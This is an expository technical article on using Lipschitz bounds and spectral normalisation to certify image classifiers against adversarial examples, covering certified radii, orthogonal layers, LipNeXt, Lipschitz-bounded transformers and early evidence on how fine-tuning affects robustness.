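# Spectral normalisation and Lipschitz constraints as a defence for neural networks, and what fine-tuning does to them

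## Lipschitz constants, spectral norms and fine-tuning

A Lipschitz constraint on a neural network limits how far its output can move when its input moves by a given distance. A common way to impose one is spectral normalisation, which divides each weight matrix by the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Researchers use such constraints to defend classifiers against adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker has altered slightly so that the classifier gets them wrong. If the limit is known, they can quickly calculate a distance within which no alteration can change a particular prediction.

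Developers often adapt a trained network to a new task by fine-tuning it, which means training some or all of its weights further on new data. Fine-tuning can change the network's Lipschitz bound and which inputs lie close to the boundary between two classes. Either change could undo the defence.

### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took images that a trained network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change to the pixel values that would produce a chosen wrong label. They found one for every image and network they tried, and the changes were hard to see. In their examples for the image classifier AlexNet, every altered image is classified as an ostrich, with an average distortion of about 0.0065 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Random noise is far less effective. Noise with a standard deviation of 1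 made handwritten digits hardly readable, but about half were still classified correctly, whereas optimised changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

According to the history in *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), Biggio and colleagues, working in computer security, had independently shown that an attacker could evade support vector machines and neural networks in this way. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) rejected early explanations based on overfitting and nonlinearity and attributed the vulnerability to the networks' largely linear behaviour. In a linear function of many thousands of pixels, tiny changes to each pixel can all push the output in the same direction and add up to a large change.

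### The Lipschitz constant and the layerwise bound

A classifier computes one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. Write F(x) for the list of scores at input x. The Lipschitz constant of F is the smallest number L for which

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and x′. The double bars stand for ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared coordinates. For a smooth function with a single output, L is simply the steepest slope anywhere.

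Computing L exactly for a large network is hard, so the usual approach is to bound it layer by layer. A linear layer sends x to Wx + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b a list of biases. Subtracting one output from another cancels the biases and leaves W(x − x′). The most that W can stretch any vector is its largest singular value, also called its spectral norm, so this is the layer's Lipschitz constant. The ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has constant 1. When one function feeds another, the first stretches a distance by at most L₁ and the second stretches the result by at most L₂, so the combined constant is at most L₁L₂. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) prove this in two lines in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*. The network's true constant is therefore at most the product of all the layers' constants, which is called the layerwise bound.

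A convolution is also a linear map, but its spectral norm is that of the large matrix that applies the kernel at every position of the image. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) shows that this norm can exceed the spectral norm of the kernel, written out as a matrix, by a factor that depends on the layer's geometry. After training, batch normalisation multiplies channel i by γᵢ/√(σᵢ² + ε), where γᵢ is a learned factor, σᵢ² the running estimate of the channel's variance and ε a small constant. Its Lipschitz constant is the largest of these multipliers in absolute value. A channel with γ = 1 and a running variance of 0.01 therefore contributes a factor of about 10, even if the weight matrices have small spectral norms. Where a network adds the outputs of two branches, as residual networks do, the branches' Lipschitz constants add.

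Standard attention, the central operation of transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. Brau and colleagues attribute this to the layer multiplying its input by weights that also depend on the input. A standard transformer therefore has no finite layerwise bound unless its designers limit the size of the inputs or change the layer.

Szegedy and colleagues published the first layerwise analysis of this kind alongside their discovery of adversarial examples. For an ordinarily trained AlexNet, they computed upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant of each layer: 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutional layers, and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the three fully connected ones. The product of these bounds, which they did not calculate, is about 790,000. With a bound that large, a change too small to see could in theory alter the network's scores enormously. They noted, however,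 that a large upper bound does not prove that adversarial examples exist.

A layerwise bound can be four times the true Lipschitz constant even in a network of two layers. Let W₁ = diag(2, 0.5) and W₂ = diag(0.5, 2), with a ReLU between them. Each matrix has spectral norm 2 and the ReLU has Lipschitz constant 1, so the layerwise bound is 2 × 1 × 2 = 4. But W₂ reverses the scaling that W₁ applies to each coordinate, so the network only replaces negative inputs with zero, and its true Lipschitz constant is 1. The bound would be exact only if W₁ and W₂ stretched the same direction most.

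### The certificate

The margin of a prediction is the score of the predicted class minus the score of the runner-up. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes. A margin and a Lipschitz constant together give a certified radius, a distance within which the prediction provably cannot change:

certified radius = margin / (√2 · L).

The proof is short. Let y be the predicted class, j any other class, M the margin, and δ a change to the input. Let a and b be the amounts by which δ changes the scores of y and j. By the definition of L,

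a² + b² ≤ L² · ‖δ‖².

Since (a − b)² + (a + b)² = 2(a² + b²), the difference a − b cannot exceed √2 · L · ‖δ‖ in size. The lead of y over j was at least M to begin with, so after the change it is at least

M − √2 · L · ‖δ‖,

and this stays positive as long as ‖δ‖ is below M / (√2 · L). The √2 covers the worst case, in which the winner's score falls and the rival's score rises by the same amount. Any upper bound on L can stand in for L itself, at the price of a smaller radius.

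A two-class classifier can use a single score whose sign gives the class. The certified radius is then |score| / L, without the √2, because the score cannot reach zero until the input has moved at least that far.

For the input (0.9, 0.2), the two-layer network's scores are 0.9 and 0.2, so the margin is 0.7. The certified radius is 0.7 / (4√2), or 0.124, with the layerwise bound of 4, and 0.7 / √2, or 0.495, with the true constant of 1. The nearest point on the decision boundary, (0.55, 0.55), is also 0.7 / √2 away, so no proof could give a larger radius for this input. The single-score version gives the same radius, since the difference between the two scores is 0.7 and its Lipschitz constant is √2. A refinement by Tsuzuku and colleagues raises the layerwise radius from 0.124 to 0.170 by treating the last layer separately. It divides the margin by the product of the bound for the earlier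 layers, here 2, and the length of the difference between the two classes' rows in W₂, here about 2.06.

A low Lipschitz constant does not help by itself. If spectral normalisation is applied to the example network after training, dividing both matrices by 2, the layerwise bound falls from 4 to 1, but the margin also falls from 0.7 to 0.175, and the certified radius is still 0.124. Training has to produce large margins while the constraint is applied. Brau and colleagues make the same point about 1-Lipschitz networks, which are built so that their Lipschitz constant is at most 1 for every setting of their trainable parameters. If these networks are trained without regard to margins, their certified radii are correct but close to zero.

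A large margin also does not help without a low Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues plotted the margin of an ordinary 56-layer residual network (ResNet-56) around one photograph. The margin dropped from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A Lipschitz-bounded network had a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same photograph.

On real networks, the gap between the bound and the true constant can be much wider than in the two-layer example. Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated that the layerwise bound of a small, ordinarily trained image classifier was 39.9 times its true constant. They estimated the true constant from the steepest gradients they could find, which can only underestimate it, so 39.9 may overstate the gap. The median certified radius was 0.012, while the median size of the adversarial changes found by an attack was 0.97. They then trained the same architecture with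 a loss that requires a margin proportional to the bound. The estimated ratio fell to 1.42 and the median certified radius rose to 1.02. How loose a layerwise bound is therefore depends on whether the network was trained to take it into account.

### Certified robust accuracy and accuracy under attack

Researchers report robustness in two ways. Certified robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a stated size. It counts only correct predictions because a certificate establishes only that a prediction is stable, and the prediction may still be wrong. Accuracy under attack is the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly after a particular attack has altered them. Projected gradient descent, a standard attack, alters the input in many small steps that raise the network's error, while keeping the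 total alteration within a set size.

The true robust accuracy lies between certified robust accuracy and accuracy under attack. Certified robust accuracy can be too low because a loose bound leaves some safe inputs without a proof. For example, with the bound of 4, the input (0.9, 0.2) has no certificate against changes of size 0.3, although no change of that size can alter its predicted class. Accuracy under attack can overestimate robustness, since a better attack may find changes that the first one missed. Tuning the attack has exposed weaknesses in many defences that had looked strong.

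Certified robustness and measured robustness to attack can differ widely on the same model. Tsuzuku and colleagues trained a 16-layer residual network on photographs of house numbers with their margin-enlarging loss and could certify a radius above 0.029 for more than half of the test images. Under attack, the same network kept 86.90% accuracy at perturbations of size 0.2 and 55.11% at 0.5. The attack ran for 100 iterations from a single starting point, so one with more iterations or starting points might have lowered both accuracies.

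The proof behind a certificate assumes that the value of L is correct. If a program underestimates L, it overstates every radius it certifies. This has happened in practice. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable errors in the reference code of GloRo, an established method for certified training.

The distinction also separates two families of defence. Adversarial training, the most common alternative to Lipschitz constraints, trains the network on inputs perturbed to raise the loss. It can make a network much harder to fool, but the search for the worst perturbation during training is approximate, and the trained network has no guarantee of robustness. Studies of adversarially trained models therefore report accuracy under attack. Such a model never had a useful proven bound, so losing robustness in fine-tuning does not violate one.

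### Kinds of fine-tuning

The source model is the model before fine-tuning, and the target model is the model after it. The fine-tuning method determines how much of the source model is retained.

| Kind of fine-tuning | What training changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| New final layer only (linear probing) | A fresh last layer | Every earlier layer |
| Last k layers | The weights and biases of those layers | The layers before them |
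| All weights (full fine-tuning) | Every weight and bias | Only the architecture |
| Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) | Two thin matrices beside each adapted weight matrix | The original weight matrices |
| Biases only (BitFit) | The bias terms | Every weight matrix |

A new task usually has new classes, in which case any of these methods also needs a new final layer. The target model's margins then do not carry over from the source model, whether or not the layers below have changed.

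LoRA is the one method here that can change a layer's spectral norm even though the original weight matrix stays fixed. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) freezes a weight matrix W₀ and trains a correction BA, where B is tall and thin, A is short and wide, and their shared inner dimension r, the rank, is small. The layer computes W₀x + BAx, with the second term scaled by a constant. B starts at zero, so the target model begins as an exact copy of the source model. For GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, a rank of one or two was enough where the full rank was 12,288, and at rank 4 the file stored for each task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. After training, the developer can add the scaled correction to W₀ and store the sum as an ordinary weight matrix. The target model's spectral norm is that of the sum, and a low rank doesn't bound it, because rank limits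 the number of independent directions in the correction but not its size.

*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (Li, Noirot Ferrand et al., 2025) compares seven methods: full fine-tuning, linear probing, LoRA, BitFit, adapters, Compacter and (IA)³. Adapters are small trainable modules placed between frozen layers, Compacter is a form of adapter with fewer parameters, and (IA)³ multiplies activations by learned factors. These three leave the old weight matrices unchanged but add new operations between input and output, each with its own Lipschitz constant. Batch normalisation adds a similar complication. Even when every weight is frozen, its running estimates change with the new data during fine-tuning unless the developer fixes them.

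Researchers have drawn three lessons about such networks. The first is to build the bound into the architecture, so that no setting of the trainable parameters can break it. The second is that fine-tuning gradually reduces robustness. Li and colleagues are a main source for this view. They fine-tuned a vision transformer pre-trained in the ordinary way, without a Lipschitz constraint, and saw its accuracy under attack rise early in training and then decline. The third lesson is to keep enforcing the constraint during fine-tuning.

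## The case for building a Lipschitz bound into the network

Supporters of built-in bounds want a guarantee that takes little computation. A developer who knows a network's Lipschitz constant in advance needs only one forward pass (the ordinary calculation of the class scores) to find the margin, and one division to turn the margin into a certified radius. Brau and colleagues say that no currently known method gives such a guarantee with less computation.

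The guarantee also holds for any attack, because its proof uses only the size of the change to the input. It covers every change within the certified radius, including those that no existing attack would find. Defences without a proof have often failed against better-tuned attacks.

The guarantee covers only changes to the input whose Euclidean length is within the certified radius. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees usually puts it far outside that radius because so many pixels change, even though a person would barely notice.

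Two other methods give guarantees but need more computation. Formal verification takes a trained network, an input and a distance, and looks for a proof that no change within that distance alters the prediction. Solving this problem exactly is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so practical verifiers solve a simplified version and sometimes return no answer. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of the input and takes a majority vote of the predictions. It works with any classifier, but the guarantee holds only with a stated probability, and higher confidence requires more copies.

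### Spectral normalisation step by step

*Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues, 2018) introduced spectral normalisation to improve the training of generative adversarial networks. Such a network has a generator that produces images and a discriminator that learns to tell them from real ones. If the discriminator separates the two perfectly, its output can become flat around the generated images, which leaves the generator no gradient to learn from. Earlier methods limited the discriminator's slope at sampled points, whereas Miyato and colleagues constrained its weights to limit the slope everywhere. Their experiments measured the quality of the generated images, not robustness to attack.

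The method first estimates each matrix's spectral norm. Computing every singular value at every training step would be slow, so Miyato and colleagues use power iteration, which starts with a random vector u of length 1. Each round multiplies u by the weight matrix W and then by Wᵀ (W with its rows and columns swapped), and rescales the result to length 1. The multiplications scale the part of u along each singular direction by the square of that direction's singular value, so the direction with the largest value soon dominates. The length of Wu is the estimate. For the matrix W₁ = diag(2, 0.5) from the two-layer example, starting from (1, 1)/√2, the estimate is 1.458 before the first round, 1.996 after it and 1.99999 after the second. Training changes the weights only slightly from one step to the next, so a program that keeps u between steps can run one round per step.

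The next step is the division. Writing σ for the spectral norm, the layer uses

W̄ = W / σ

in place of W. All singular values shrink by the same factor, so diag(2, 0.5) becomes diag(1, 0.25). If every layer does this and every activation function has Lipschitz constant 1, the layerwise bound is 1.

Finally, training has to take the division into account when it updates W. Let G be the gradient of the training objective with respect to the normalised matrix W̄, and let p and q be the left and right singular vectors that belong to σ. The gradient with respect to W is

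(1/σ) · (G − λ · pqᵀ),

where λ is the sum of the products of matching entries in G and W̄. The first term is the usual gradient. Miyato and colleagues interpret the second as a penalty on the most stretched direction, with a strength λ that adapts to the data. Multiplying the whole gradient entry by entry with W and adding up gives zero, which means that training gains nothing by making W larger overall.

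Power iteration approaches the spectral norm σ from below, because no vector of length 1 can be stretched by more than σ. Dividing a layer's weights by this estimate may therefore leave its true norm slightly above 1, and Miyato and colleagues recorded values of about 1 to 1.05 during training. This hardly matters for generating images, but in a certificate the errors multiply across layers. Ten layers with a norm of 1.05 each have a layerwise bound of 1.63, so radii calculated with an assumed bound of 1 would be 63% larger than the layerwise bound supports. Brau and colleagues point to Gram iteration, which bounds the norm from above, as a way to avoid the problem.

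Tobler and colleagues also describe how badly a faulty certifier can fail. In one of their demonstrations, the GloRo code certified a model as robust at a radius of 1.58 on 98.42% of the test images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, even though adversarial examples existed within that distance.

Spectral normalisation sets the spectral norm of each layer to a chosen value. The penalty that Yoshida and Miyato proposed in 2017 instead adds a term to the loss that grows with the spectral norm. The final norm depends on the balance between that term and the rest of the loss, so the penalty does not guarantee a particular bound in advance. A developer can still compute a certificate by measuring the network's layers after training.

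Miyato and colleagues also tried multiplying the normalised matrix by a learned factor. This improved image generation, but it removes the fixed bound, because the layerwise bound becomes the product of the learned factors.

### The norm of a convolution

For convolutional layers, Miyato and colleagues reshaped the kernel into a matrix with one row per output channel and divided it by that matrix's spectral norm, which generally differs from the norm of the convolution.

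A 3 × 3 single-channel kernel with every entry equal to 1/3 becomes, as a matrix, one row of nine numbers. The row's Euclidean length is 1, so the method leaves the kernel unchanged. If the padding wraps around the edges and the input image has uniform brightness, each output pixel is the sum of nine equal inputs divided by 3, which is three times the input. The layer therefore stretches this image by a factor of 3.

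A factor of 3 is the worst case for a 3 × 3 kernel that moves one pixel at a time, because each input pixel appears in at most nine windows. Miyato and colleagues acknowledged that the two norms differ, but only by a fixed factor, which a discriminator may tolerate. In a certificate, the factors multiply across layers, so if each of ten layers had a supposed bound of 1 that was too low by a factor of 3, the bound for the whole network would be 59,049 instead of 1. Dividing every layer's weights by a further 3 would restore a valid bound, but it would shrink many kernels more than necessary.

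Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018), in *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*, run power iteration on the convolution itself. Multiplying by the large matrix means applying the convolution, and multiplying by its transpose means applying a transposed convolution, which standard software includes, so the program never has to write out the matrix. The method works for any stride and padding. In their comparison, reshaping the kernel did not properly control the norm of the convolutional layers, and networks trained that way performed worse on test data.

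### Training under the constraint

Normalising the two-layer example after training left its certified radius at 0.124. Training with the normalisation in place can do better.

Suppose the training data contain both classes, and raising either diagonal entry of the normalised first matrix, diag(1, 0.25), would improve the objective equally. G is then the identity matrix and λ is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. The formula gives a gradient of diag(−0.125, 0.5) for W₁, so an update lowers the large entry a little and raises the small one. Repeated updates make the two entries equal, and the normalised matrix becomes the identity. If the second matrix changes in the same way, the network stops shrinking directions that the constraint allows it to preserve. Its predictions are unchanged and its layerwise bound is 1, but the input (0.9, 0.2) now has a margin of 0.7. The certified radius is 0.495, which is four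 times the earlier value and equal to the distance to the decision boundary.

A suitable loss can train the network for such margins directly. A network with Lipschitz constant L needs a margin above √2 · L · ε to certify a radius ε. For a 1-Lipschitz network and a radius of 36/255, a common choice in this research, the margin must exceed about 0.2. One loss described by Brau and colleagues penalises any shortfall from this target. GloRo instead adds an extra class whose score is the runner-up's score plus √2 · L · ε. An input is certified at radius ε exactly when the extra class does not have the highest score, so ordinary classification training also trains for certification.

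Farnia and colleagues added spectral normalisation to adversarial training to improve robustness on new images. Adversarial training often produces networks that resist attacks on their training images much better than attacks on new ones. Their version scales down a weight matrix only when its norm exceeds a limit β, which they chose by testing several values on held-out images. They trained AlexNet against a one-step attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Normalisation lowered accuracy under attack from 98% to 93% on training images but raised it from 54% to 63% on test images. The test gain was 11 percentage points for a multi-step attack and 4 for a third type of attack. Test accuracy improved in almost all of the 42 combinations of dataset, network and training method they tested.

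Spectral normalisation alone also made AlexNet more robust, though less so than adversarial training alone. These experiments measured accuracy under attack and did not certify any predictions. The perturbations on CIFAR-10 had a Euclidean size of about 2.44, roughly 17 times the radius of 36/255. A layerwise certificate would probably cover few images at that size, so the experiments support spectral normalisation more as an aid to training than as a way to prove robustness.

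### Orthogonal and near-orthogonal layers

The identity matrices in the example are orthogonal. A square matrix Q is orthogonal if QᵀQ is the identity. Such a matrix preserves the length of every vector, because ‖Qx‖² = xᵀQᵀQx = ‖x‖², so all its singular values are 1. Rotations and reflections are also orthogonal. A layer with different numbers of inputs and outputs can use a semi-orthogonal matrix, which also has spectral norm 1. If the layer has fewer outputs than inputs, the matrix must map some directions to zero, but it preserves the length of any vector perpendicular to all of them.

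Orthogonal layers tighten the layerwise bound because they don't shrink any direction. In the original two-layer example, the bound was four times too large because each matrix shrank the direction that the other stretched. A product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so multiplying their norms gives the exact norm of the product.

The activation functions can still shorten a vector, as ReLU does whenever it replaces a negative number with zero. Many 1-Lipschitz networks therefore use GroupSort, which sorts the activations within small groups and so changes only their order.

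Brau and colleagues classify methods for building such layers by where the constraint is imposed. The earliest approach, Parseval networks, adds a penalty to the loss for the distance between WᵀW and the identity. Like other penalties, this brings WᵀW close to the identity but does not strictly enforce the bound.

Most later methods use a parameterisation, a formula that converts any matrix θ of free parameters into a valid weight matrix. One such formula is the exponential of θ − θᵀ. For a 2 × 2 matrix, θ − θᵀ has zeros on the diagonal and t and −t off the diagonal, and its exponential is a rotation by the angle t, whatever value t takes in training. After training, the developer can usually compute the weight matrix once and store it, so predictions take no more computation than in an ordinary network.

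Near-orthogonal methods give up exact orthogonality but keep the bound. The almost-orthogonal layer (AOL) divides each column of θ by the square root of the sum of the absolute inner products of that column with every column, including itself. This keeps the spectral norm at or below 1 without power iteration. If the columns are already orthogonal, AOL rescales each one to length 1, so it turns diag(2, 0.5) into the identity, whereas spectral normalisation gives diag(1, 0.25).

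Convolutions are harder to constrain. A Fourier transform splits a convolution with wrap-around padding into one small matrix per frequency, and the layer is 1-Lipschitz exactly when each of these matrices has spectral norm at most 1. A method such as the Cayley transform, another formula for orthogonal matrices, can then constrain each small matrix separately. This requires a Fourier transform and its inverse in every convolutional layer, at prediction time as well as in training.

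Miyato and colleagues argued against forcing all singular values to 1, because a network should be able to discard useless directions and an orthogonality penalty pushes it to use them all. When they widened the last layers of the discriminator, image quality deteriorated with the penalty but not with spectral normalisation. This objection is weaker for certification, where layers that shrink the distances between inputs also shrink the classification margin. The networks with the best certified results now use orthogonal or near-orthogonal layers.

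### LipNeXt

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) presents the largest of these networks. Earlier certified networks mostly had 32 million parameters or fewer, and making them larger soon stopped helping. Hu and colleagues attributed much of this to the computation needed to keep the matrices orthogonal.

LipNeXt stores orthogonal matrices and updates them by rotation. The optimiser removes the part of the gradient that would break orthogonality, converts the rest into a small rotation and multiplies the current matrix by it. Computing the rotation exactly requires a matrix exponential, which is slow. Since the updates of a large network are small, the first few terms of the exponential's power series are accurate enough, and using them adds at most five matrix multiplications per update. The approximation errors accumulate, so once per pass through the data the program replaces each matrix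 with the nearest orthogonal one. The bound therefore depends on the optimiser, since an ordinary gradient update could break it.

The network also has no learned convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around padding preserves all distances only if its kernel has one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a kernel only shifts the image and possibly flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some of its channels by one position in each direction and leaves the others in place. An orthogonal matrix mixes the channels before the shift and its transpose undoes the mixing afterwards, so different blocks can shift different combinations of channels. The block ends with another orthogonal matrix and an activation that takes the absolute value of some channels and leaves the rest unchanged.

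The table gives accuracy on unaltered images and certified robust accuracy at each radius, in per cent. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of small photographs. ImageNet has 1,000 classes of larger ones, and Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Dataset | Parameters | Generated training images | Unaltered | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | No | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 | – |
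| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | Yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | 256 million | No | 57.4 | 44.1 | 31.9 | 22.2 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | 512 million | Yes | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 | – |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 256 million | No | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 | – |
| ImageNet, trained for radius 36/255 | 2 billion | No | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – | – |
| ImageNet, trained for radius 1 | 2 billion | No | 41.0 | – | – | – | 22.4 |

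These radii are small. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. A change of Euclidean size 36/255, or 0.14, could alter one of them by 0.14 or all of them by about 0.0025, which is less than one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels.

On ImageNet at radius 1, the best previous Lipschitz result in the comparison was 14.2%, so LipNeXt gained about 8 points. At radius 36/255, LipNeXt reached 41.2% without generated training images. BRONet, a convolutional 1-Lipschitz network with 86 million parameters, reached 37.6% without generated images and 40.7% with them. LipNeXt therefore leads by 3.6 points when neither network uses generated images, but by only 0.5 when BRONet does.

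Older networks also remain ahead at a radius of 108/255. Without generated training images, AOL certifies 49.0% of CIFAR-10 at this radius and another near-orthogonal network certifies 47.1%, compared with 45.9% for a LipNeXt with 64 million parameters. Both older networks are much less accurate on unaltered images, at 71.6% and 73.3% compared with 81.5% for LipNeXt.

Hu and colleagues describe the gains from size as non-saturating. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, quadrupling the width of a 32-layer network raised certified robust accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Extra depth helped less. At a fixed width, accuracy by the same measure rose from 22.4% with 8 layers to 26.9% with 64, then fell to 26.8% with 128. On the full ImageNet, doubling the parameters from 1 to 2 billion added only 1.3 points at radius 1 and 0.9 points at 36/255.

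Training is fast for a network of this size. On eight H100 processors, the 2-billion-parameter model takes 17.8 minutes per pass through ImageNet, compared with 10.5 minutes for BRONet, which is less than a twentieth of the size. Part of the speed comes from low-precision arithmetic. Brau and colleagues caution that the validity of the Lipschitz constant then depends on numerical accuracy throughout training as well as in the certification step.

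### Transformers

Most large models are transformers, whose standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. An attention layer replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of the vectors in the sequence, and the weights come from products between those vectors.

A sequence of three one-number tokens, 0, t and −t, demonstrates the problem. Suppose the layer weights each token by the exponential of its product with the first token, scales the weights to sum to 1, and outputs the weighted average. The first token is 0, so all three weights are equal and the average is 0. If the first token moves to a small positive number δ, the weight of t rises, the weight of −t falls, and the average moves by about (1 + 2t²)/3 times δ. This factor is 67 for t = 10 and 6,667 for t = 100, and it grows without bound as t increases, so no single Lipschitz constant can cover every t.

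In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) changed the transformer architecture so that it has a finite Lipschitz bound. They divided the dot products of queries and keys by the vectors' dimension d instead of its square root, which gives attention a Lipschitz constant of 1 as long as the input vectors have at most unit size. An ordinary residual connection adds a block's output to its input, so even a 1-Lipschitz block can double the bound, and twelve of them can raise it to 4,096. Newhouse and colleagues replaced this sum with a weighted average of input and output, which is 1-Lipschitz if the block is. They also removed layer normalisation, whose sensitivity has no useful limit when a token's values are nearly equal.

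They constrained the weights again after every training step. Besides spectral normalisation, they tested spectral soft cap, which reduces large singular values and leaves small ones almost untouched. Spectral normalisation worked better with Muon, an optimiser whose updates have a limited spectral norm, than with the more common AdamW. They designed spectral soft cap for Muon and did not test it with AdamW.

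A transformer with 2 million parameters and a Lipschitz bound below 2 predicted Shakespeare's text with 60% accuracy. Its validation loss of 1.29 was better than the 1.47 of an unconstrained baseline, although the baseline may not have been carefully tuned. At 145 million parameters, a model with a bound of 10 reached 21.2% accuracy on internet text, compared with 39.4% for the unconstrained baseline. Allowing larger weights raised accuracy to 36.5% but also raised the bound to 10¹¹⁰. Matching the baseline took four times as much training text and a bound of 10²⁶⁴.

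A certificate based on a bound of 10²⁶⁴ would be worthless, because any realistic margin would give a radius far below the smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can represent. The true constant may be much lower. On one large batch of text, the largest activation in this model was 160, against 148,480 in the baseline. The model therefore appears to operate far from the worst case the bound allows, but one batch cannot prove that the true constant is lower.

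These are all accuracies on ordinary text prediction, not certified robust accuracies. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### The limits of layerwise bounds

In 2018, Huster and colleagues objected that the usual ways of bounding a network's Lipschitz constant restrict the network more than limiting the constant itself would. The absolute value function, for example, has a Lipschitz constant of 1 because its output never changes faster than its input. A ReLU network can compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but the two weight matrices each have spectral norm √2, so the layerwise bound, their product, is 2.

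No ReLU network with one hidden layer can represent |x| with a product of spectral norms below 2. Let a be the total slope contributed by the hidden units that are active only to the right of zero, and b the total slope from those active only to the left. Units active on both sides add the same amount to both slopes. The network's slope must be 1 on the right and −1 on the left, so a − b = 2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of the two spectral norms is at least |a| + |b|, which is at least a − b = 2. If a developer limits both norms to 1, the network cannot represent the function.

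The reply is to change the building blocks. One residual layer computes x + 2 · ReLU(−x), which is exactly the absolute value of x. This layer belongs to a family called CPL, whose algebra guarantees a Lipschitz bound of 1, whereas adding the Lipschitz constants of the layer's two branches gives a looser bound of 3. LipNeXt uses the absolute value directly as an activation.

Brau and colleagues cite more general results. Anil and colleagues proved that GroupSort networks with constrained norms can approximate every Lipschitz function, although they measured distance by the largest coordinate difference instead of Euclidean length. Murari and colleagues proved in 2025 that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function on a closed, bounded set of inputs.

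These theorems answer the objection for functions with a single output. Brau and colleagues know of no such result for functions with several outputs, which a classifier with many classes needs. The theorems also show only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them.

### The cost in accuracy

Certified networks make more mistakes on unaltered images than ordinary networks do. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that earlier Lipschitz networks often failed to fit even CIFAR-100 and did much worse on ImageNet.

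A limit on the Lipschitz constant does not in itself cause these mistakes. Newhouse and colleagues, citing Béthune and colleagues, note that dividing a classifier's scores by its Lipschitz constant makes it 1-Lipschitz without changing any of its predictions. In one of their experiments, two small CIFAR-10 networks had the same 45% accuracy on unaltered images, although one had a layerwise bound of 15.2 and the other 7,618.8. The network with the lower bound kept more of its accuracy under attack. Farnia and colleagues likewise found that an ordinarily trained AlexNet reached 79% on CIFAR-10 with or without spectral normalisation. None of these networks was especially accurate to begin with, so the comparisons cannot rule out that a bound would reduce the accuracy of stronger ones.

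Training for large margins lowers accuracy. If two images of different classes are a distance D apart, their certified radii cannot add up to more than D, because the decision boundary has to pass between them. As the required radius grows, more pairs of images cannot both meet it, and the network misclassifies more difficult images in exchange for larger margins on easy ones. On ImageNet, the 2-billion-parameter LipNeXt had 57.0% accuracy on unaltered images when Hu and colleagues trained it for a radius of 36/255, and 41.0% when they trained it for a radius of 1. Developers can adjust this trade-off, for example through the loss's temperature setting, which trades ordinary accuracy for certified robust accuracy at large radii.

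More training data can recover part of the loss. When Hu and colleagues added generated images to CIFAR-10, the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt improved from 85.0% to 88.2% on unaltered images and from 73.2% to 79.2% at a radius of 36/255. Brau and colleagues report Prach and Lampert's finding that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified robust accuracy, so each further gain takes twice as many new images as the last. Brau and colleagues doubt that data alone can close the gap.

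## The case that fine-tuning wears robustness away

Certified networks are somewhat less accurate on unaltered images, and a developer who accepts that loss will want the robustness to last. Several studies have found that fine-tuning reduces robustness, but none of them started with a Lipschitz-constrained network, and all of them measured accuracy under attack instead of certified robust accuracy.

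Most of their attacks limit the change in each pixel value separately. A limit of 8/255 lets an attacker raise or lower every value by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. Such a change to a CIFAR image can have a Euclidean length of up to 1.74, about 12 times the certified radius of 36/255.

### Retraining the last layers

Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning*, investigated which layers of a network make it robust. They divided adversarially trained residual networks for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 into 17 blocks each. They gave the last block new random weights and trained it on unaltered images, with the other blocks frozen. They repeated this with the last two blocks, the last three, and so on up to the whole network.

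The CIFAR-10 source model classified 87.25% of unaltered images correctly, and 45.84% under a 20-step projected gradient attack with a limit of 8/255. An ordinarily trained network scored 95.01% and 0.00% on the same two tests. Retraining only the final layers slightly raised accuracy under attack. When Shafahi and colleagues retrained more blocks, accuracy under attack dropped suddenly. They concluded that the robustness comes mainly from the features that the frozen layers compute.

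The sudden drop is only indirect evidence about fine-tuning. Fine-tuning normally starts from the source model's weights, but this experiment replaced the weights in those blocks with random ones, erasing what the blocks had learned. The training images also came from the source task rather than a new one, a difference that *CARTL* (2021), a later study of robust transfer, emphasises.

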